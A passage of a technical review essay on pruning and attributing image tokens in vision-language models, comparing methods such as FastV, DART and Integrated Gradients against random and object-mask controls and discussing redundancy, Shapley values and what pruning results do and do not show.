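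In this example, taking the best token from each row would answer all three questions. Windowed FastV tests the same idea on a real model. At 144 tokens, it recovered 3.4 points of FastV's 5.2-point deficit against random selection, and at 64 tokens it recovered 9.0 of 10.9. So uneven coverage explains most of the deficit. But windowed FastV never overtook random selection, which suggests that early-layer attention helps little even in choosing between tokens in the same part of the image.

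The reversed control is also weaker evidence than it seems, because reversing FastV's ranking reverses its position bias too. Reversed FastV presumably keeps tokens mostly from the top of the image, so its poor results may be partly due to what photographers tend to put there. Testing whether attention carries information beyond position would require reversing the ranking within each window.

### Why flawed pruning can go unnoticed

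FastV's bias toward the bottom of the image lowered scores only slightly on many benchmarks. When Endo and colleagues discarded 75% of the tokens after layer 3, their model's score fell by 3.5% on questions about scientific diagrams, 3.7% on counting objects and 7.7% on GQA, a benchmark of spatial reasoning about everyday scenes. But it fell by 42.0% on TextVQA, and by 86.0% to 91.0% on four benchmarks where the model has to locate an object from a description.

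One possible explanation is that tokens at the bottom of the image had already picked up the information the model needed from the top during the first three layers. To test this, the researchers recorded which tokens FastV kept, then ran the model again with only those tokens from the start. Scores on the tested tasks fell little or not at all, so the tokens FastV had chosen largely by position were nearly as good on their own.

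This case shows that good accuracy after pruning doesn't mean the kept tokens were the important ones. Results on the object-location tasks clearly showed that the ranking was defective, yet the pruned model still did well on most of the other tasks.

The researchers also ran the model with no image tokens at all. Scores dropped substantially on most benchmarks, but not on the diagram questions or VizWiz. So a benchmark can require an image without requiring any particular part of it. The common precaution of checking that a model fails without the image does not rule this out.

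Locating objects is a harder test because the model has to find the edges of an object as well as recognize it. Wen and colleagues counted an answer as correct if the overlap between the predicted box and the true box was more than half of their combined area. With 77.8% of the image tokens removed, random selection preserved 23.2% of performance, pooling 22.7%, windowed FastV 20.2%, FastV 18.8% and SparseVLM 4.8%. Covering the image evenly helped, but every method lost more than three quarters of the original performance.

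Since these tasks punish bad selections, they are also better at comparing rankings. Endo and colleagues tried several rules, keeping about a quarter of the tokens, and averaged the scores over the four object-location benchmarks:

| Rule | Pruning after layer 3 | Pruning after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| FastV's attention ranking | 5.9 | 23.3 |
| The same without position encoding | 16.7 | 27.3 |
| Evenly spaced tokens | 28.0 | 30.3 |
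| Attention without position encoding, plus some evenly spaced tokens | 27.2 | 35.6 |

Removing the position encoding from the ranking almost tripled the score at layer 3, but a grid that ignores the image's content did better. At layer 8, combining attention with a sparser grid beat the full grid by 5.3 points. The combined rule keeps somewhat more tokens, which may account for some of that gain. But the extra tokens brought no gain at layer 3, so the attention ranking seems to have become more useful by layer 8.

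To check this, the team gave the model only the tokens that attention without position encoding had selected at a given layer. The other tokens were absent from the start, so they could not pass on information before being discarded. On RefCOCO, an object-location benchmark, the model scored 16.3 with the layer-3 selection and 29.8 with the layer-8 selection. This is good evidence that the later ranking chose better tokens.

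In *LearnPruner*, Takezoe, Li and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in LLaVA-1.5-7B. They measured attention from the text to the image at one layer of a full run, then used it to choose which 90% of the image tokens to discard at layer 2 of a new run. When that layer was anywhere from layer 8 to the middle layers, the model kept more than 95% of its performance across five benchmarks. Wen and colleagues tested random selection on four of the same benchmarks, and their scores with 64 tokens work out to about 85% of the full model's. The setups differ, but the gap of about ten points suggests that middle-layer attention picks out useful tokens.

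Attention in the vision encoder seemed a weaker guide to which tokens to keep. Takezoe and colleagues used a segmentation tool to separate foreground objects from background. Random foreground tokens did about as well as the tokens with the highest summary-token attention in the whole image. Ranking only the foreground tokens by attention worked better than ranking all of them, especially when few were kept, so some of the top-ranked tokens in the whole image must have been poor choices.

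### Shrinking the image instead

Another control does without token selection altogether. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Using the Right Benchmark*, simply shrank the image before giving it to Qwen2-VL-7B, which accepts images of different sizes. Halving the height and width leaves a quarter as many tokens. They compared this with FastV, VisionZip, PruMerge+, which merges tokens as well as selecting them, and DART, which drops tokens that resemble others. The figures are the average share of performance kept over eight benchmarks:

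| Tokens left | Smaller image | Four pruning methods |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 91.0% | 82.7–84.9% |
| 11.1% | 77.6% | 70.2–72.5% |
| 6.25% | 71.0% | 59.5–63.2% |
| 4% | 66.4% | 52.1–58.3% |
| 1% | 55.4% | 37.4–47.3% |

The smaller image scored higher than pruning at every size. The encoder computes new tokens for it, each covering a larger area of the scene, so they are not a selection of the original tokens. The comparison is therefore better evidence about the benchmarks than about any ranking of tokens. Many benchmark questions need only a blurry overview of the image, and a pruning method can score well on those without identifying the important tokens.

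Charts were an exception. On ChartQA with 11.1% of the tokens, the smaller image scored 24.8 and VisionZip scored 48.4, compared with 81.6 for the full model. Liao and colleagues suggest that pruning does better when fine detail matters, because it can keep the labels and numbers at full resolution. This explanation fits ChartQA but not OCRBench, a test of reading text, where the smaller image scored 48.8 and the best pruning method scored 41.0.

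The researchers then tried to isolate the questions that require detail. They took the questions that the full model answered correctly and called them "difficult" if the model got them wrong with the smaller image and "simple" if it got them right. With a quarter of the tokens, the pruning methods answered 50% to 54% of the difficult questions correctly. Liao and colleagues interpret this as a reversal of the earlier result, showing that advanced methods are useful for difficult questions.

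The comparison with shrinking is unfair because the smaller image scores zero on the difficult questions by definition. Any method that makes different mistakes would beat it there, and guessing would get about half of the yes-or-no questions right. The study does not include random pruning, which would have been an informative control. Comparisons between the pruning methods are fairer, since the filter did not depend on any of them. VisionZip scored 51.2 on the difficult chart questions and FastV scored 35.0, so the two rankings differ in how well they preserve the information those questions need. The pruning methods also got 13% to 15% of the simple questions wrong, even though a blurry image was enough to answer every one.

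Shrinking the image also provides a rough control for the relevance maps from Lei and colleagues, who used the same model. With a quarter of the tokens, the learned predictor averages 90.4% of full performance on the seven image benchmarks the two studies share, and the smaller image averages 90.5%. This is only an approximate tie, because the studies used different image sizes and got different full scores on some benchmarks. But it means that the predictor's results are not much evidence that it finds important tokens.

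Pruning with the real relevance maps seems to work better than using the smaller image. It preserved 97% of performance on MMStar, compared with 88%, and 100% on MME, a broad test of perception and reasoning, compared with 98%. The MMStar result is some of the better evidence for these maps, though it comes from one benchmark and two different setups.

### Different tokens, similar scores

Song, Ham and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Is Visual Token Selection?*, tested whether different methods that do well agree on which tokens to keep. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, they compared summary-token attention with a diversity rule, which favors tokens that are relevant to the question and unlike one another. Overlap here means the number of tokens in both selections divided by the number in at least one of them. With 64 of 576 tokens, they found:

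| Benchmark | Score with attention | Score with diversity | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextVQA | 52.1 | 51.7 | 0.26 |
| VQAv2 | 73.2 | 75.4 | 0.20 |
| MMBench | 61.3 | 61.2 | 0.22 |
| GQA | 55.6 | 58.7 | 0.18 |

An overlap of 0.18 to 0.26 means that the two selections shared about 20 to 26 of their 64 tokens, far more than the 7 or so that two random selections would share. Still, more than half of the tokens in each selection were missing from the other, and the scores were almost identical on two of the benchmarks.

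Song and colleagues note that the overlap was higher, between 0.30 and 0.39, when each method kept 128 tokens instead of 64. The overlap expected by chance is also higher with 128 tokens, at about 0.12 compared with 0.06, so the lower overlap with 64 tokens does not mean that the methods disagree more about the most important ones.

Two pruning methods can also have similar accuracy but get different questions right. On GQA with 64 tokens, a diversity-only version of the team's method was right and an attention-only version wrong on 8.1% of all questions, and the reverse happened on 5.3%. That means exactly one version was right on 13.4% of the questions, although their scores differed by less than three points. Without any pruning, small, harmless changes to the image changed whether the model was right on 4.3% to 5.6% of the questions. The two versions differed on far more questions than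 that, so each seems to preserve evidence that the other loses.

The harmless changes included mild noise, slight blurring and a faint blue tint. They barely affected the unpruned model's GQA score, which was 61.9 with the original images and between 62.0 and 62.3 with the altered ones. They had a larger effect on attention. Only 70% of the 64 most-attended tokens were still in the top 64 after the change. That is much more than the 11% expected by chance, but a pruning method with a budget of 64 tokens would have replaced about 19 of them for reasons unrelated to what the image shows.

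To test whether this instability matters, the team measured each token's attention in several altered versions of an image and divided the standard deviation by the mean. Among tokens with similar average attention, removing those with unstable attention did less harm than removing those with stable attention. A token whose high attention varies between versions is therefore probably less useful than one whose attention stays high.

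Song and colleagues built a pruning method, CoRePruner, that combines the diversity rule with attention weighted by stability. The stability weighting had a small practical benefit, adding between 0.1 and 0.4 points on TextVQA, GQA and MMBench with 64 tokens. Combining diversity with attention helped more on some tasks. On GQA, the full method scored 59.0 and the attention-only version scored 56.0.

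FastV gained a poor reputation on LLaVA-1.5, but its results on a newer model are mixed. Song and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B with 256 of 1,296 tokens and found that FastV kept 96.1% of performance over four benchmarks, compared with 94.2% for DivPrune, which selects tokens only for diversity. With 128 tokens, DivPrune did better, keeping 89.5% compared with FastV's 87.3%. The study didn't test random selection on this model, so it is unclear how much of either result depends on choosing the right tokens.

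### What a pruning result supports

Good accuracy after pruning shows that, for one model, task and token budget, the kept tokens are usually sufficient. A benchmark average doesn't show whether they are sufficient for any particular image, and other sets of tokens may work equally well.

The low overlap that Song and colleagues found also limits how many tokens could be indispensable. If the model answers a question correctly with either of two 64-token selections that share 20 to 26 tokens, only the shared tokens could be indispensable, because the model can answer without each of the others. A third selection might work without some of the shared tokens too. The accuracy of one pruned model doesn't show which tokens are indispensable, or whether any are.

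The kept tokens can also be sufficient without being necessary, because other tokens in the image can act as a backup for them, much as "nice" partly made up for the loss of "very good" in the film review model. Testing whether they are necessary requires removing them and leaving all the others in place.

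## Does removing top-ranked tokens do more damage than removing other tokens?

Researchers run this test by overwriting the top-ranked tokens and counting how often a correct answer turns wrong. For comparison, they also overwrite a similar number of tokens chosen in other ways:

- Random tokens show how much damage to expect when the choice of tokens ignores the image.
- Object tokens cover the object in question, according to an outline or box from human annotators.
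- Large-norm tokens are vectors of unusual length. Earlier research on vision encoders found a few of these in the background of most images and suggested that they store information about the whole picture.

The experiments below all replace a token with the average image token from thousands of ImageNet photos, which keeps the sequence at its normal length.

### Recognizing objects in LLaVA-1.5

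Neo and colleagues ran this comparison on LLaVA-1.5, so these are early results. They used simple photos containing one small object of a given kind and ran three tests. They asked the model to describe the image and checked whether it named the object, asked "Is there a [object] in this image?", and asked open questions such as "What is on the bed?". They computed Integrated Gradients for the logit of "Yes" in the yes/no question and used the same scores in all three tests.

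The table gives the percentage of correct answers that became wrong. The average token counts for the object rows apply to the first two tests.

| Tokens overwritten | Number | Description | Yes/no | Open question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 12.6 | 33.3% | 15.4% | 33.3% |
| Object and adjacent tokens | 33.4 | 71.8% | 51.3% | 86.7% |
| Integrated Gradients | 20 | 33.3% | 20.5% | 17.8% |
| Integrated Gradients | 40 | 48.7% | 35.9% | 50.0% |
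| Integrated Gradients | 100 | 76.9% | 51.3% | 84.4% |
| Large norm | 3.1 | 5.1% | 0% | 3.3% |
| Random | 40 | 2.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Random | 250 | 24.4% | 0% | 16.7% |

Removing 40 tokens chosen by Integrated Gradients did far more damage than removing 40 random ones. Removing about 33 tokens on and around the object did even more damage, and matching that damage took roughly 100 tokens chosen by Integrated Gradients. Most of the object-based selection's advantage came from the ring of tokens around the object. Removing only the tokens on the object made a third of the descriptions fail, the same as removing 20 tokens chosen by Integrated Gradients.

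Removing the large-norm tokens did little damage, though there were only about three per image. LLaVA-1.5 does not seem to depend on them to recognize an object.

The paper describes a filtered set of 4,318 images, but the description and yes/no figures for LLaVA-1.5 probably come from about 40, because every percentage in those two columns matches a whole number of cases out of 39 or 41. If so, removing the object's tokens and those adjacent to it produced 28 description failures, and removing 40 tokens chosen by Integrated Gradients produced 19, which is fairly weak evidence of a difference. The open-question figures fit a sample of 90, with 78 failures against 45, so that gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

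The team also tested LLaVA-Phi, a related model with a different language model. Its yes/no percentages fit a sample of 488. In that sample, removing the object's tokens and the tokens adjacent to them caused 86.5% of answers to fail, compared with 26.6% for removing 40 tokens chosen by Integrated Gradients. So removing the object mask does more damage, though how much more is uncertain in LLaVA-1.5.

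### Naming and locating objects in InternVL-3.5

In *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026) repeated the experiment on both sizes of LLaVA-1.5 and on the newer InternVL-3.5-8B. In their classification test, the model lists the objects in a photo, choosing from a fixed set of categories. In the localization test, it gives the coordinates of a box around a named object, and the score is the success rate averaged over three levels of strictness. They computed Integrated Gradients separately for each task, using the correct category as the target for classification and the box coordinates for localization.

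InternVL-3.5 receives each picture twice, as a small overview and as up to six detailed tiles. The object covered about 13% of the overview's tokens and 10% of the tiles' tokens, so the closest comparison is with the top 16% by Integrated Gradients, which is a somewhat larger selection. These are the accuracies that remained:

| Tokens overwritten in InternVL-3.5-8B | Classification | Localization |
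|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3% | 72.6% |
| Object | 33.2% | 11.3% |
| Top 8% by Integrated Gradients | 74.7% | 30.1% |
| Top 16% by Integrated Gradients | 71.0% | 16.2% |
| Top 48% by Integrated Gradients | 59.5% | 3.2% |
| Random 16% | 83.0% | 70.5% |
| Random 48% | 81.7% | 59.0% |

In classification, overwriting the object's tokens lowered performance by 50 points, while overwriting the top 16% of tokens ranked by Integrated Gradients lowered it by only 12. Even overwriting almost half of all image tokens in ranked order did less damage than overwriting the object's tokens. In localization, the two losses were much closer, at 61 points for the object's tokens and 56 for the top-ranked ones.

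A second dataset, Pascal VOC, gives a cleaner comparison because the researchers overwrote equal numbers of object tokens and top-ranked tokens. InternVL's classification accuracy fell from 97.1% to 52.9% without the object's tokens, but only to 89.3% without the top-ranked ones. Its localization accuracy fell almost equally, from 85.8% to 26.4% without the object's tokens and to 27.0% without the top-ranked ones.

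So the same attribution method looks poor on one task and good on the other, probably in part because localization is easier to disrupt. A model can name a dog from whatever part of it survives, but a box is wrong if any side is badly off. Overwriting a random 48% of the tokens lowered localization by 14 points and classification by less than 2, which fits this explanation. A selection that leaves parts of the object in place can therefore make the box wrong without changing the label.

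### Video and spatial relations

Two other studies compare object tokens with random ones but do not test an attribution method. They help show how far we can trust the object mask as a standard for judging attributions.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *CIRCUITPROBE*, studied models that answer questions about short videos. They kept only questions that a model answered correctly, so accuracy before any overwriting is 100%. The table shows what remained in two 7-billion-parameter models trained on video:

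| Tokens overwritten | LLaVA-NeXT, open | LLaVA-NeXT, yes/no | LLaVA-OneVision, open | LLaVA-OneVision, yes/no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 354 object tokens | 17.3% | 62.3% | 60.8% | 78.8% |
| 634 tokens on and near the object | 7.4% | 44.9% | 51.7% | 63.0% |
| 900 random tokens | 89.3% | 98.4% | 90.4% | 97.1% |

The object tokens matter more than a much larger number of random ones. When the team replaced the object's tokens with the embedding of its name, such as "towel", LLaVA-NeXT's accuracy on open questions rose from 17.3% back to 82.9%. This suggests that the model failed because the object's identity was missing, not because the overwritten positions disrupted its processing. But the name often reveals the answer to a question like "Which object did the person throw?", so a large recovery is not surprising.

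In the version of LLaVA-OneVision trained on images, accuracy on open questions fell by about 15 points whether the team overwrote 13 large-norm tokens, 100 random tokens or 900 random tokens. If missing content were the cause, overwriting 900 random tokens should have done more harm than overwriting 100. Some other difference between the altered and unaltered runs probably accounts for the drop, so the damage from removing the object should be measured from the random-token control, not from 100%. The image-trained 34-billion-parameter LLaVA-NeXT had the same problem with larger drops, losing 46 points with 100 random tokens and 40 points with 900, so I would put little weight on the 34B results.

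*Grounding Isn't Knowing* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests spatial relations with photos of two household objects. The model has to draw a box around each object and say how they are positioned, for example whether the first is to the left of the second or behind it. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, overwriting the tokens that covered the first object, on average 4.2% of the image tokens, cut the accuracy of that object's box from 84.5% to 19.6%. Accuracy on the spatial relation fell only from 96.1% to 94.8%, compared with 95.4% after overwriting the same number of random tokens.

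The same tokens in the same photos were therefore necessary for the box but almost irrelevant to the relation, so only an attribution for the box needs to rank them near the top.

The team concludes that the model does not need precise locations to judge spatial relations. This seems right, but the model may still have had rough cues to where the missing object was. The team overwrote only one object at a time, and in a photo of two objects, the position of one often suggests the position of the other. The patch of identical average vectors could also show where the object had been. When the team overwrote the adjacent tokens as well, 6.7% of the image in total, relation accuracy fell to 89.7%, compared with 94.5% when it overwrote an equal number of random tokens. Some of the useful information was evidently just outside the object. We can learn little about relations from the LLaVA-1.5-7B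 results, because that model scored 24.8% on these four-way questions before the team overwrote anything, which is no better than guessing.

### Is Integrated Gradients unfaithful?

Integrated Gradients' large lead over random selection is evidence that it finds tokens the model uses, even though the two image studies might suggest otherwise. But random selection is a weak control when the object is small. In the LLaVA-1.5 experiment, the object covered about 13 of 576 tokens, so 40 random tokens would include fewer than one of them on average. Beating that control shows that the ranking favors influential tokens, but not that it orders them correctly.

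The choice of photos also favors the object mask in this comparison. Neo and colleagues covered each object with noise and kept the photo only if the model recognized the object in the original but not in the noisy version. Schaumlöffel and colleagues applied a similar rule after erasing the object and filling the gap with a realistic background. They had good reason to, because models often report an absent object when its surroundings suggest it. After the object was erased, the three models still reported it in 27% to 45% of cases when listing objects, and in 56% to 70% when answering yes-or-no questions.

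But this rule keeps only the photos in which hiding the object makes the model fail. It discards those in which the model can get the answer from the surroundings. In those photos, a faithful attribution might well give the surroundings high scores, and overwriting the object would do little damage.

Suppose that 60 of 100 photos pass the filter (these numbers are invented). Overwriting the object breaks 48 of those 60 answers and none of the other 40, while overwriting the tokens ranked highest by Integrated Gradients breaks half of the answers in each group. Overwriting the object then breaks more answers on the filtered photos (80% versus 50%) but slightly fewer on the full set (48% versus 50%). Neither study reports ablations on the photos it discarded, so the size of the real effect is unknown. It could be large, since Schaumlöffel and colleagues kept only 2,248 of 6,403 objects, although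 they dropped some of the others because a model missed the object in the original photo.

A mismatch between the scores and the test is a less convincing explanation. Neo and colleagues computed scores for "Yes" and used them to predict failures in descriptions and open questions, where different tokens might matter. But the object mask also outperformed the scores on the yes/no questions, and in LLaVA-Phi its lead was largest there. Schaumlöffel and colleagues matched the target to the task and still found a wide gap in classification.

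Smaller mismatches remain in both studies. Neo and colleagues scored only the logit of "Yes", but whether a yes/no answer flips depends on the difference between the logits of "Yes" and "No". Schaumlöffel and colleagues ranked tokens by the magnitude of their scores. If that means the absolute value, their top-ranked tokens include some that counted against the correct answer, and overwriting those would help the model.

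### What a scattered selection leaves behind

The most plausible explanation for much of the gap is that the object mask removes a compact block of tokens, while those selected by Integrated Gradients can be scattered across the image, leaving neighbors with similar content in place. Several results suggest that such neighbors can substitute for the removed tokens.

Neo and colleagues kept only photos in which hiding the object's pixels with noise made the model fail. But overwriting the tokens at the object's position made only 33.3% of descriptions and 15.4% of yes/no answers fail. The noise hid the object before the image reached the vision encoder, whereas the researchers overwrote the tokens after the encoder had mixed information between patches. Some of the object's content had probably reached tokens they did not overwrite, which would explain why also overwriting one ring of neighboring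 tokens more than doubled the number of failed descriptions.

Schaumlöffel and colleagues also found redundancy among the object's own tokens. When they overwrote all but the outermost ring of these tokens, InternVL's classification accuracy fell by just 1.5 points. This figure probably understates the importance of the interior tokens, because a small object may have none. InternVL's two views of each picture, an overview and a set of tiles, provide clearer evidence. Overwriting the object only in the overview lowered classification accuracy by 9.5 points, and overwriting it only in the tiles lowered it by 6.6. Overwriting it in both lowered accuracy by 50.1 points, about three times the sum of the separate losses. Removing top-ranked tokens can therefore do little damage if they cover most of the object in one view but leave enough of it in the other.

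Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models*, measured individual tokens' contributions in a way that takes more account of backups. They overwrote many subsets of image tokens in LLaVA models and fitted a linear regression that predicts the answer's logit from which tokens were intact. Each token's coefficient estimates its average contribution across these subsets. Most of the important tokens lay on the main object, but only a sparse subset of the object's tokens contributed, along with a few from the background. The task was to name the main object in a photo, so the pattern may differ for harder questions.

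If only some of an object's tokens contribute, a ranking could identify them correctly, and removing them could still do less damage than masking the whole object, because the mask also removes neighbors that could replace them. A fairer comparison would also overwrite the neighbors of the tokens that Integrated Gradients selects, or use random blocks with the same shape as the object, but neither image study did this.

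The results do show that removing the top-ranked tokens is a poor way to stop a model from recognizing an object. Removing a different set of similar size does much more damage, and Integrated Gradients did not find that set. It therefore failed to identify a necessary set of tokens, which is different from scoring individual tokens wrongly.

The object mask can also fail to identify the image tokens a model uses. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* describes a test with several lettered shapes on a blank canvas.

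In this 2026 paper, the model still named a shape's letter every time when the text could not attend to any image token in the box around that shape. It still succeeded in 84.2% of cases when the text could not attend to any image token closer to that shape than to any other. The paper attributes this to the vision encoder, which spreads a shape's content to distant tokens when nothing separates the shapes. Other image tokens could still attend to the hidden ones inside the language model, so some of the content may have spread there instead. Either way, a mask around the object would have missed tokens that were enough to produce the answer.

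## How do the tests handle tokens that duplicate or depend on each other?

Overwriting an object in both of InternVL's two views of a picture did a lot of damage, but overwriting it in only one did little because the other view served as a backup. A token can also be useless alone but essential in combination with another.

Two invented cases show how tests of single tokens work on duplicate and dependent tokens. Let v(S) be 1 if the model can give its answer using only the tokens in S, and 0 if it can't. In the first photo, tokens a and b show the same red car, and either is enough to answer "What color is the car?" In the second, a and b each show one digit of a house number, and the model needs both to read it.

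| | Duplicates | Joint need |
|---|---|---|
| v with neither token | 0 | 0 |
| v with a alone, or b alone | 1 | 0 |
| v with both | 1 | 1 |
| Gain from restoring one token alone | 1 | 0 |
| Cost of removing one token | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value of each token | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Someone who only removed tokens would conclude that the car's tokens don't matter, and someone who only restored tokens would conclude that the digits' tokens don't matter.

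Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe the same pattern for components inside language models. They compare duplicates to an OR gate and components that are needed together to an AND gate. Restoring components one at a time finds both inputs of an OR gate and neither input of an AND gate, and removing them does the reverse. They also note that backup components in real models usually compensate only partly for a removed one. In one study of language models, other components made up for about 70% of a removed component's effect, so about 30% could still be measured. If image tokens behave similarly, removing one of two near-duplicates will lower the score a little but understate that token's importance.

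Even together, the two tests can miss tokens the model uses. Suppose a model can recognize a face from any two of three patches. Removing one patch from the full image has no effect, and neither does restoring one after all three are removed, yet the model can't recognize the face without them.

### Shapley values

The Shapley value from the film review example handles all three cases because it averages a token's contribution over every order in which the tokens could be added. When there are two tokens, the first one added gets full credit if they are duplicates, and the second gets it if the model needs both. Each token comes first in one of the two orders, so its value is 0.5 in both cases. In the face example, the second patch added always gets the credit, so each patch has a value of 1/3.

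For n tokens, an equivalent formula sums over the sets S that do not contain token i:

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the tokens in S come before i.

Shapley values show that a token is involved, but not how. The score is 0.5 for both the car and the house number, although removing one token breaks only one of the answers. Duplicates also split their credit. If 20 patches carry the same information and any one of them is enough to raise v by 1, each gets 0.05. A patch that adds 0.1 and has no duplicate gets 0.1, so it ranks above all 20, although the information they share adds ten times as much.

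The exact calculation needs v for every subset, which is infeasible for LLaVA-1.5's 576 tokens. Averaging over randomly chosen orders gives an estimate, but 100 orders would still take about 57,600 runs of the model for one answer. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, found in experiments on small image classifiers that individual pixels gave too many subsets to approximate accurately, so they blocked out groups of pixels instead. Grouping makes the calculation feasible but no longer gives a value for each pixel.

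### Restoring and removing single tokens

*RI-Prune*, from November 2026, applies both single-token tests to multiple-choice questions about several images at once. Masking a token means replacing its vector with zeros while keeping its place in the sequence. The researchers mask tokens before they enter the language model and record the logit of the correct option. For each token k, they compute:

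restore-one score = logit with only k intact − logit with every image token masked

remove-one score = logit with every image token intact − logit with only k masked

To evaluate a pruning method, the team adds up the scores of the tokens it keeps and subtracts the total for an equal number of random tokens. When keeping 4.6% of the image tokens, FastV and VisionZip did only slightly better than random selection on both scores. The team's own method, also called RI-Prune, does not use attention and beat random selection by much more. The team concluded that attention is a weak guide to which tokens matter when a question involves several images.

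The accuracy results are kinder to attention. These are the averages over four multi-image benchmarks for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, also with 4.6% of the tokens:

| Selection | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All tokens | 63.1 |
| RI-Prune | 50.7 |
| VisionZip | 46.8 |
| FastV | 44.9 |
| Random | 40.1 |

VisionZip achieved almost two thirds of RI-Prune's gain over random selection, and FastV achieved almost half. That is hard to describe as marginal.

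One possible reason for the discrepancy is that adding up individual scores ignores how tokens interact. Keeping both of the car's tokens gives a restore-one total of 2 and a remove-one total of 0, although the pair is worth 1. Keeping both digits of the house number gives 0 and 2, although that pair is also worth 1. The face's three patches total 0 on both scores. A more direct test would run the model once with only the kept tokens and once with only the others. These two runs per question would include every interaction, whereas the probes need two runs for every image token.

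The team also found that its gains were considerably larger on the restore-one score than on the remove-one score. It takes this as a sign that attention-based methods are especially bad at finding tokens that support the answer on their own. Redundancy could also explain the difference. If most of the evidence is duplicated elsewhere in the images, removing any single token has little effect, and no selection can do much better than random on the remove-one score.

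Because both probes use the raw logit of the correct option, they count a token as evidence for that option even if it raises the logits of options A, B, C and D equally and leaves their relative probabilities unchanged. Using the decision margin between the correct option and its strongest rival would avoid this.

### Being useful and being used

Both probes measure support for the correct answer, which is not always the answer the model gives. Wang, Wu and colleagues show how much this can matter in *When Token Pruning is Worse than Random* (2025). They had earlier used a version of the restore-one score based on the correct answer's probability. They removed all image tokens but one at a chosen layer of the language model, and compared that probability with the probability after removing them all.

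Keeping only the top quarter of tokens by this score at layer 10 improved LLaVA-1.5-7B's performance by 27.8% on MME and 6.1% on TextVQA. Qwen2.5-VL-7B performed about as well when pruned by the same score as it did unpruned. Wang and colleagues suggest that low-scoring tokens distract the model from the important ones.

That may be part of it, but the score is computed from the correct answer, so the selection favors tokens that push the model toward that answer. In the fork and spoon example, it could discard the fork's tokens even though they led the model to say "No". Beating the full model is therefore good evidence that the score finds useful tokens, but not that it finds the ones behind the model's own answers. Running the same probes on the model's own answer would fix this.

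As with FastV, the score also depends on the layer. By layer 10, the model may already have used much of a token's information, so the score measures only what the token still adds. Heimersheim and Nanda similarly warn that a component restored at a late layer carries the influence of everything it received from earlier layers. The probes in *RI-Prune* avoid this problem by masking tokens before the first layer.

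Wang and colleagues also used their score to compare pruning methods on 200 MME questions. In the early layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B, tokens chosen for diversity had a higher total score than tokens chosen by attention, whether the methods kept 10%, 25% or 50% of tokens. This was true even though the total counts each duplicate at full value, which should, if anything, favor methods that keep duplicates.

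### A good set is not a list of the best tokens

Keeping the highest-scoring tokens is not always the best choice, even if each token's score is perfect. Suppose a and b are duplicates that raise v by 6 if at least one is present, and c independently raises it by 2. The Shapley values are 3, 3 and 2, so choosing two tokens by score would keep a and b, which together raise v by 6, whereas a and c would raise it by 8.

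Moving c above b would fix this ranking, but in other cases no ranking works. Suppose c is worth 4 on its own, and d and e are worth 10 together but nothing separately. The best single token is c, and the best pair is d and e. A ranking that puts c first also has c in its top two, so it can't give both the best token and the best pair.

*RI-Prune* used the same scores to keep 4.6% of the tokens in two ways. Keeping the highest-scoring tokens from all the images together gave an accuracy of 48.8, while keeping equally many from each image gave 50.7. Some lower-scoring tokens were evidently more useful to the selection than the higher-scoring ones they replaced.

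Wen, Gao and colleagues (2025) build a pruning method on this idea in *Stop Looking for "Important Tokens" in Multimodal Language Models*. They object that methods such as FastV score each token once, with all the others present, and then discard many tokens as if the scores stayed the same. With the two car tokens, removing b raises the harm of removing a from 0 to 1, but the score for a doesn't change.

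Their method, DART, first chooses a few reference tokens, which they call pivots. It measures the similarity between a pivot p and another token x by the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

dup(p, x) = (p · x) / (‖p‖ ‖x‖)

A cosine of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles. DART keeps the pivots and the tokens least similar to them. In the main experiments, it uses eight pivots and prunes after the language model's second layer. This table compares DART with FastV when both remove 88.9% of the image tokens. The figures are percentages of full performance, averaged over ten benchmarks for the LLaVA models and seven for the others.

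| Model | DART | FastV |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 93.7% | 77.3% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 93.9% | 86.4% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 87.5% | 84.0% |
| MiniCPM-V 2.6 | 76.1% | 68.4% |

FastV is easy to beat on LLaVA-1.5. In the earlier study with pooled and reversed selections, random selection kept 89.1% on that model with the same number of tokens. The two studies use slightly different benchmarks, but their FastV results are within a point of each other, so DART's lead over random selection is probably about five points. That is still a real improvement, and DART also beat the best of the other methods on LLaVA-1.5 by 2.2 points.

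DART loses more performance on Qwen2-VL and MiniCPM-V. Wen and colleagues attribute this to how these models compress the image before it reaches the language model. Qwen2-VL merges tokens and MiniCPM-V condenses the patches into a shorter sequence, so each remaining token carries more information and has fewer duplicates.

The choice of pivots made little difference. With 128 tokens left in LLaVA-1.5-7B, seven ways of choosing pivots kept between 94.9% and 97.2% of performance. Pivots with the highest attention gave 96.9%, those with the lowest gave 96.7%, and random ones gave 96.0%. The researchers take this as a sign that removing duplicates matters more than finding important tokens. But only four of the eight pivots were image tokens, so the test varied the importance of only about 3% of the selection. Stronger evidence is that DART chose nearly all the other tokens without any measure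 of importance and still beat methods that rely on such a measure. The selections from two of the pivot rules shared less than half their tokens, similar to the low overlap between good selections described earlier.

The paper also derives a limit on how much DART can change a model's output, but the proof holds only if all token vectors have the same length. A token vector that points the same way as a pivot but is half as long has a cosine similarity of 1 with it, so DART would treat the token as a perfect duplicate even though the two vectors are far apart.

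Another weakness is that DART compares tokens only with the pivots, so two tokens that it keeps can still duplicate each other. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FP-Prune*, compare every pair instead. They scale each token's vector to length 1, call the result u, and repeatedly remove the token with the highest value of

r(i) = 1 + 2 Σ (u_i · u_j)²

where the sum runs over the other tokens still in the set. Take two identical tokens, a and b, and a token c at right angles to both. At first r is 3 for a and b and 1 for c. Once the method removes a, the value for b falls to 1, and b is no more expendable than c. A method that never updated its scores would remove b next.

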